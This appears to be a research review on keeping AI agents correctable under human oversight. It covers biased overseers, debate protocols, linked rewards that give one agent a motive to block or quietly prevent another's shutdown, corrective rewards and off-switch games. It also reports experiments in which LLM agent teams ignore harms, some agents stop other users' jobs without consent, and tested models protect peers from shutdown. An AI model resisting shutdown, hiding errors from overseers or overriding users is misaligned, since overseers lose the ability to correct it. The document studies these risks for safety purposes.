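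For a small error of size ε, the human's loss is roughly 0.64ε. If the overseer could set any reward, and the error was equally likely to be in either direction, the human's average loss would be 0.01 + ε². The list of schedules therefore loses its advantage once errors reach about 0.015, or 1.5% of the range of θ. Choosing ā = 1.56 would double this tolerance to about 0.03, but the human would have to be sure that w was no more than 0.1.

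An overseer that knows its estimate is uncertain would also stop reporting it honestly. With w = 0.1 and ā = 1.8, the overseer loses about 0.28 per unit from a small understatement and about 1 per unit from a small overstatement. It loses less by understating because that pushes most actions in the direction it prefers. It therefore does best to report a figure it thinks is 78% likely to be too low, so its own bias affects the result again.

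The extreme actions deter lies but not sincere misjudgements, and language models misjudge in predictable directions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that AI monitors judge their own outputs too leniently, especially incorrect code and harmful computer actions. A model overseeing its own work might sincerely mistake a bias of 0.3 for one of 0.2. With ā = 1.8, the human would then lose 0.081, almost as much as by ignoring the agent and fixing the action at ½. Unrestricted reward setting would be safer here, because the same mistake would lead the agent to choose θ + 0.2, and the human would lose only 0.04.

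The agent must also respond to small differences in reward. When θ is near 0 or 1, it only slightly prefers the right action to an extreme one, even after an honest report. The difference is 0.08 at θ = 0.95 and zero at θ = 1. An agent that ignored differences below 0.05 might take an extreme action whenever θ was within 0.03 of either end.

The agent must also be able to take the extreme actions. If the action is the share of a budget to spend, the agent must be able to spend 180% of the budget or minus 80%, though a negative share may be meaningless. The human must leave these harmful options open and attach rewards to them, although the usual precaution would be to forbid them.

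Knowledge Problem objects that the whole model is static, because beliefs are fixed and nobody can revise the rules when conditions change. With repeated use, the human could treat each extreme action as evidence that the overseer had misjudged the agent, and correct the overseer's later estimates, but only after the agent had acted.

### Rules that need less knowledge

Other recent theory offers weaker guarantees that depend on less information. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies delegation without an overseer. The human knows only an upper limit on the agent's bias and wants to keep the average loss low at every possible θ. With a bias of ½, no fixed set of permitted actions can guarantee an average loss below ¼, but choosing the set at random can keep it at or below 3/16 for every θ. To do this, the human fixes the action at ¼ one third of the time and otherwise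 lets the agent choose anything from ½ to 1.

The best rule of this kind always offers one default action, always forbids those just above it, and sometimes adds a higher range whose limits are random. The gap stops the agent from choosing an action slightly above the default, so it leaves the default only when θ is high enough to justify a larger move. For a bias of up to 0.3, the rule guarantees a loss of no more than 0.081, compared with 0.09 if an agent with a bias of 0.3 were free to choose. This is a small improvement, but it doesn't require anyone to measure the agent's bias.

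A human who consults an overseer can limit the effect of any one report. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) models an adviser who tells the truth with a known probability and otherwise says whatever would do the most damage. The best response is to accept moderate advice as given and treat extreme advice as if it were the closest advice still worth trusting.

For example, suppose a human thinks an agent is equally likely to be safe (0) or dangerous (1), and chooses a level of restriction between 0 and 1, again with a squared loss. An adviser knows the answer and is honest 80% of the time. On average, ignoring the adviser loses 0.25, and following it completely loses up to 0.2. Choosing 0.2 when the adviser says "safe" and 0.8 when it says "dangerous" loses at most 0.16. If the adviser were honest less than half the time, the human should ignore it on yes-or-no questions like this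 one. With more than two possibilities, advice can be worth using at much lower levels of honesty. The list in Proposition 10 has no such safeguard, because the overseer's claim sets the agent's charge in full, however extreme the claim is.

The human can also limit how many cases the overseer affects. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that advises on medical treatment and may be trying to do harm. Suppose 25% of patients need the treatment, and the AI receives only one fact, which separates 1% of patients from the rest. Its reports must match the known overall rate, so it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients. Giving it more information increases both the possible benefit and harm. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment, while delegating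 only particular kinds of decisions can make sense when the AI is moderately misaligned but accurate enough.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) addresses arguments that small errors can overturn. In its protocol, one AI, Alice, supports a claim by breaking it into smaller ones, and another, Bob, looks for a flaw. Suppose the claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that two thirds do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must be wrong, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of finding an error by checking one at random. If she says that 50 do, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile. With this rule, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, but the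 result assumes that the judge's verdicts on the smallest claims are correct.

Whether debate helps a biased judge reach correct verdicts may depend on who the judge is. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested 507 people and several language models on claims they already had beliefs about. Debate helped people correct those beliefs, but it brought weaker language models no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes made them less accurate.

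## Human oversight of several agents with linked rewards

When several agents' rewards are linked, stopping one agent also changes what the others receive, so they may have a reason to interfere with the shutdown. In the Clean Up simulation, for example, the full-time cleaner would have lost all its reward if someone had switched off the agents that picked apples.

### When a human stops the other agent

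A hypothetical calculation can show the size of this motive. Agents A and B exchange rewards under the scheme that Willis and colleagues studied, so each keeps a share s of its own reward and passes the rest to the other. A human is about to stop B, which would otherwise have earned a further reward of 10.

If the human stops B, A loses 10(1 − s). If A gives up x of its own reward to prevent this, it loses only sx, because it would have passed on the rest anyway. A therefore gains by interfering as long as x is below

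10(1 − s)/s.

At s = 0.9 this limit is about 1.1. At s = 0.5, which is a team reward for two agents, it is 10. The exchange does not change B's own reason to resist. B keeps the same share of the 10 it would earn as of anything it gives up to earn it, so it would give up as much as 10 at any s. But the exchange also gives A a reason to protect B. A can act on that reason without any agreement with B, so this is not collusion.

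In a larger group, more agents have a reason to keep B running, though each has a weaker one. With seven agents and s = 0.29, close to the estimated limit for cooperation in Commons Harvest, each of the other six would give up about 4 to keep B running, or about 24 in total. Under a full team reward, each would give up 10. This is another reason to let agents keep as much of their own reward as they can while still cooperating.

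Other reward links create different motives. An auditor rewarded only for catching errors loses its source of reward when a human stops the agent it audits. In a zero-sum contest, either agent may try to get the other stopped.

These motives apply to an agent that acts to raise its reward, which a trained model may not do. Training can reinforce interference only if humans sometimes stop B during training and A is able to interfere. A could do so quietly, for instance by fixing B's visible mistakes before the human sees them.

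### Crediting A as if B had continued

The designer can remove A's motive by giving A its share of the reward B would have earned. At s = 0.5, A's share is then 5 whether or not the human stops B.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call such adjustments corrective rewards in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. In their example, a robot gives wristbands to concert-goers who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to people wearing them. Serving drinks earns reward, so the robot gives everyone a wristband. This earns an average of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if only guests who look old enough get one. The correction applies when the robot moves from the door to the bar, and subtracts the reward it then expects to earn from drinks, so extra wristbands no longer increase its total. If two agents with exchanged rewards did these jobs, the one at the door would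 have the same incentive to give everyone a wristband.

To compensate A when the human stops B, the designer has to estimate what B would have earned. Suppose s = 0.5 and B would have earned 10. If the designer's estimate is 8, A still loses 1 when the human stops B, and it would give up as much as 2 to prevent that. If the estimate is 12, A would give up as much as 2 to get B stopped.

The right credit is also unclear when B was misbehaving. Suppose the human stops B for cheating that would have earned it 10, when honest work would have earned it 4. Full credit gives A half of the 10, so A has no reason to steer B towards honest work. If the designer credits only the honest 4, A gets 2 when the human catches B and 5 when nobody does, so A has a reason to hide the cheating.

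Even a perfect credit only makes A indifferent. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how fragile this is in a game with one AI system whose reward function has an error 10% of the time. If the system is shut down, it gets the reward it would have earned by continuing from that point. If avoiding the off switch slightly lowers the system's total reward, the human can stop the faulty version and comes out ahead on average. If avoiding the switch slightly raises that reward, the faulty version avoids it, and no strategy gives the human a positive average result. A slight gain would give A the same incentive.

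Carey also considers keeping the system exactly indifferent, but then its choice would often be undefined. If the human broke every tie, the system would have to consult them whenever an action could affect shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of making it autonomous. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that an agent loses nothing by deleting the correction, though they suggest that subtracting slightly less would make it more stable.

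Other reward formulas may have these difficulties too. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of problems, no single numerical reward can meet all five conditions for accepting correction that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. The paper instead ranks goals lexicographically, with safety above the task. With linked agents, a designer could count B's reward only as part of A's task reward, so that no amount of it could outweigh A's duty to leave the off switch alone.

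### Two agents that can both ask

In the single-agent off-switch game, the agent's uncertainty gave it a reason to consult the human without any extra reward. Dable-Heath and colleagues extend the game to two agents. Each can take action α, take action β, or let the human choose for it. The human makes the best choice with probability p and the worst otherwise. The system counts as *corrigible*, or open to human correction, if the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to let the human choose.

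In one example, the agents always receive the same reward. They could be two robots dividing two resources between them. The best outcome gives a reward of 4, but the robots don't know which of them should take α and which β. If they think both divisions are equally likely to be right, the rewards imply that each does better to ask, whatever the other does, when p is above 2/3. If they are 90% sure of the right division, p must be above about 95% for both to ask.

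A possible conflict of interest changes this pattern. In another example, the agents may share a reward that is highest when both take α, or they may be playing a game in which agent 2 wants their actions to match and agent 1 wants them to differ. With even odds between the two, both always ask when p is above 75%. Below that, each asks only some of the time:

| Chance that the human chooses well | Agent 1 asks | Agent 2 asks |
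|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 60% | 80% |
| 65% | 70% | 60% |
| 60% | 80% | 40% |

Between 50% and 75%, agent 1 asks a more reliable human *less* often, for the same reason as in the audit game. A more reliable human makes asking more attractive to agent 2, so agent 1 has to ask less to keep agent 2 indifferent.

The exact rates depend on the doubtful assumption that when the human chooses well, each agent gets the best payoff available to it, even if no single choice could satisfy both. For instance, if the agents' interests conflict and agent 1 takes α while agent 2 asks, the human can give them payoffs of 2 and 3 or 3 and 2, but the model assigns 3 to both, as if each agent expected the human to take its side.

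Reward exchange would remove the conflict between the agents, but also their reason to ask the human. The two payoffs in the conflict game always add up to 5, so at s = 0.5 each agent would get 2.5 whatever happened. Only the shared task would then affect the agents' choices, and they already know that both should take α in that task. They would act without asking, even if the human cared a lot about the outcome of the conflict game.

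### A defender and an adversary

Dable-Heath and colleagues also prove a theorem about a single agent that should stay corrigible while it faces an opponent, such as a program defending a network against an intruder. The defender has two actions and isn't sure which is better. The human sees the opponent's move and tells the defender the better action with probability p and the worse one otherwise.

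Let G be how much better β is than α on average, counting cases where α is better as zero. Let L be how much better α is than β, counted in the same way. Both averages take account of how likely the defender thinks each move by the adversary is. Asking is better than taking α if

pG > (1 − p)L,

because the human's good advice gains G and bad advice loses L. Asking is better than taking β if

pL > (1 − p)G.

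The defender has a reason to ask when both conditions hold, so p must exceed the larger of G and L, divided by their sum. If G is 6 and L is 2, p must be above 75%. If the human is always right, any uncertainty about which action is better is enough to give the defender a reason to ask. If the human chooses at random, asking never has an advantage.

The adversary in this model doesn't know that the defender can consult a human. An adversary who knew this could choose moves that people tend to misjudge, making p lowest when the defender most needed advice. Dable-Heath and colleagues also expect agents to be less corrigible when there are more actions and adversaries, because the defender then learns less from the human's answer.

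Dable-Heath and colleagues suspect that learning would erode corrigibility too. As two agents learn from the human's answers, they should become more certain of what the human wants and eventually stop asking a human who sometimes errs. Limiting how far the agents can move from their original beliefs might prevent this, but the researchers did not test it.

### Learning from another agent's interruptions

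Agents can also learn from human interruptions to behave in ways that prevent them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two self-driving cars travel along a road too narrow for overtaking. Each earns reward for speed and loses some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, since it loses less reward from the penalty than from being slowed down. Adam can still brake, but he is now afraid to, even when there is snow on the road.

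A method that stops each car from learning to avoid its own interruptions would not be enough, because nobody interrupted Bob's car. El Mhamdi and colleagues attribute the problem to what each agent can observe.

Suppose two agents, A and B, each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if their choices match. If B chooses 0 in 80% of rounds, A learns that choosing 0 earns 0.8 on average and choosing 1 earns 0.2. Now a human interrupts B half the time and makes it choose 1. B chooses 0 in only 40% of rounds, so A's estimates move to 0.4 and 0.6, and A switches to 1. The task has not changed, but A has treated the interruptions as part of it. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a version of this game to prove that interruptions can mislead agents like A, called *independent learners*, which estimate only the value of their own actions.

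*Joint-action learners* instead keep a separate estimate for each combination of actions. Interruptions change how often A sees B choose 1, but not what any combination is worth. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that these agents avoid the distortion if they keep exploring and their learning rule doesn't depend on interruptions. Q-learning has such a rule. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 in every situation.

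Independent learners get the same guarantee if they receive a signal whenever a human interrupts any agent, and the training program discards the interrupted steps. If the agents exchange rewards, A would never learn from the reward it lost when a human stopped B. This has much the same effect as crediting A for B's lost work, but no one has to estimate what was lost.

However, discarding steps is safe only if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the step turns out. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that if a designer deletes every step leading to a certain state, the agents learn that this state can't occur. People often intervene because of what has just happened. Discarding those cases can also reward failure, as Cursor found when it discarded examples with broken commands.

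The guarantee is also limited to programs that store their estimates in tables, so it doesn't cover the neural networks behind language models. If the agents could settle into several equilibria, interruptions may still influence which one they reach.

### Who feels responsible in a team

The results so far concern agents that respond to rewards. Recent experiments with teams of language models varied the agents' roles, instructions and means of communication, but did not train them on linked rewards. These experiments show how existing models behave when other agents share the work.

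*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both targets, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The share of cases it caught therefore showed how the agents had traded safety against cost.

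Teams built less safe programs than single agents did, but the gap varied widely. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from a team's results on another task.

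Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each group member leaves a shared duty to the others. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than a single agent. Some agents saw the harm but ignored it, explained it away or said that another agent should deal with it. Across the five models, testing, noticing and trying to fix the problem statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which could be due to chance. The researchers assigned team structures at random but only observed these behaviours, so even the 84% figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

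Several changes to the team helped, though not equally on both tasks. The figures below are averages over the five models, in percentage points.

| Change from the ordinary team | Gain in safety, sepsis | Gain in safety, news |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| A coder designated as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| A safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Both the lead and the document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
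| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead could change any file, including those other agents had written. The document did not lead the coders to test more, so it seems to have worked differently, by making them more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

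Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager did not reliably close the gap either. Human oversight often depends on an agent raising a problem, but a coder that never runs the whole program has nothing to report, even if it is willing to speak up.

This behaviour resembles free riding, but no reward penalised the coders for effort, and they did the work they were assigned. In theory, a team reward based on the finished program would give every coder a reason to check it. The experiment can't show whether training on such a reward would work as well as appointing a safety lead. A team reward that gave more weight to costs than to missed cases would also push all nine agents towards the less safe program.

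### One agent per user

Agents that serve different people have less reason to look after the group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It covered 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for merging code, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and groups placing a joint order or booking. Agents in the teams below could message each other. The budget and queue scores are percentages of the best achievable value, and the clinic scores are the share of urgent patients seen on time without another patient losing out.

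| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as a team did.

The coordinator did better partly because it had all the information in one place. In the clinic, GPT-5.6-sol's team trailed its coordinator by 36 points when facts about a patient arrived over several calls, but by only 4 when they arrived together. Conflicting goals therefore can't explain the whole difference.

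Passivity was another problem in the larger budget-sharing teams. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite problem and stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total, so a team reward based on that total could teach agents to override each other's users.

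Some fixes required only new instructions. Paliskara and colleagues told agents in the clinic to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending a call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, above the coordinators' scores in the table. In the budget setting, adding a lead agent improved teams of every size.

A lead didn't help with joint orders, where the problem was timing. The user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but the agent had the message in view at that moment in only 47% to 67% of runs. A human's correction could also arrive too late. Paliskara and colleagues reran teams that had failed, with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73% of runs, compared with 46% when rerun without the block and 47%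 when only a lead could check out. This kind of safeguard doesn't depend on the agents' goals or how well they follow instructions.

### Separating the effect of rewards

Even without linked rewards, models may protect each other from human intervention. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all the models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, although nobody had told them to.

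An experiment on linked rewards would have to allow for this tendency. A researcher could train pairs of agents that keep all, 90% or half of their own rewards and exchange the rest, then try to stop one agent and let the other prevent this by giving up a known amount of reward. If the agents act to raise their rewards, then for every 10 its partner would have earned, the second agent should give up nothing when it keeps all its own reward, up to 1.1 when it keeps 90%, and up to 10 when it keeps half. Anything it gives up when it keeps all its own reward must be due to its earlier training or its instructions. Repeating the test with the same rewards but different instructions would show how much the result depends on the instructions, and whether making one agent responsible for carrying out human stop orders offsets the motive that the exchange creates.
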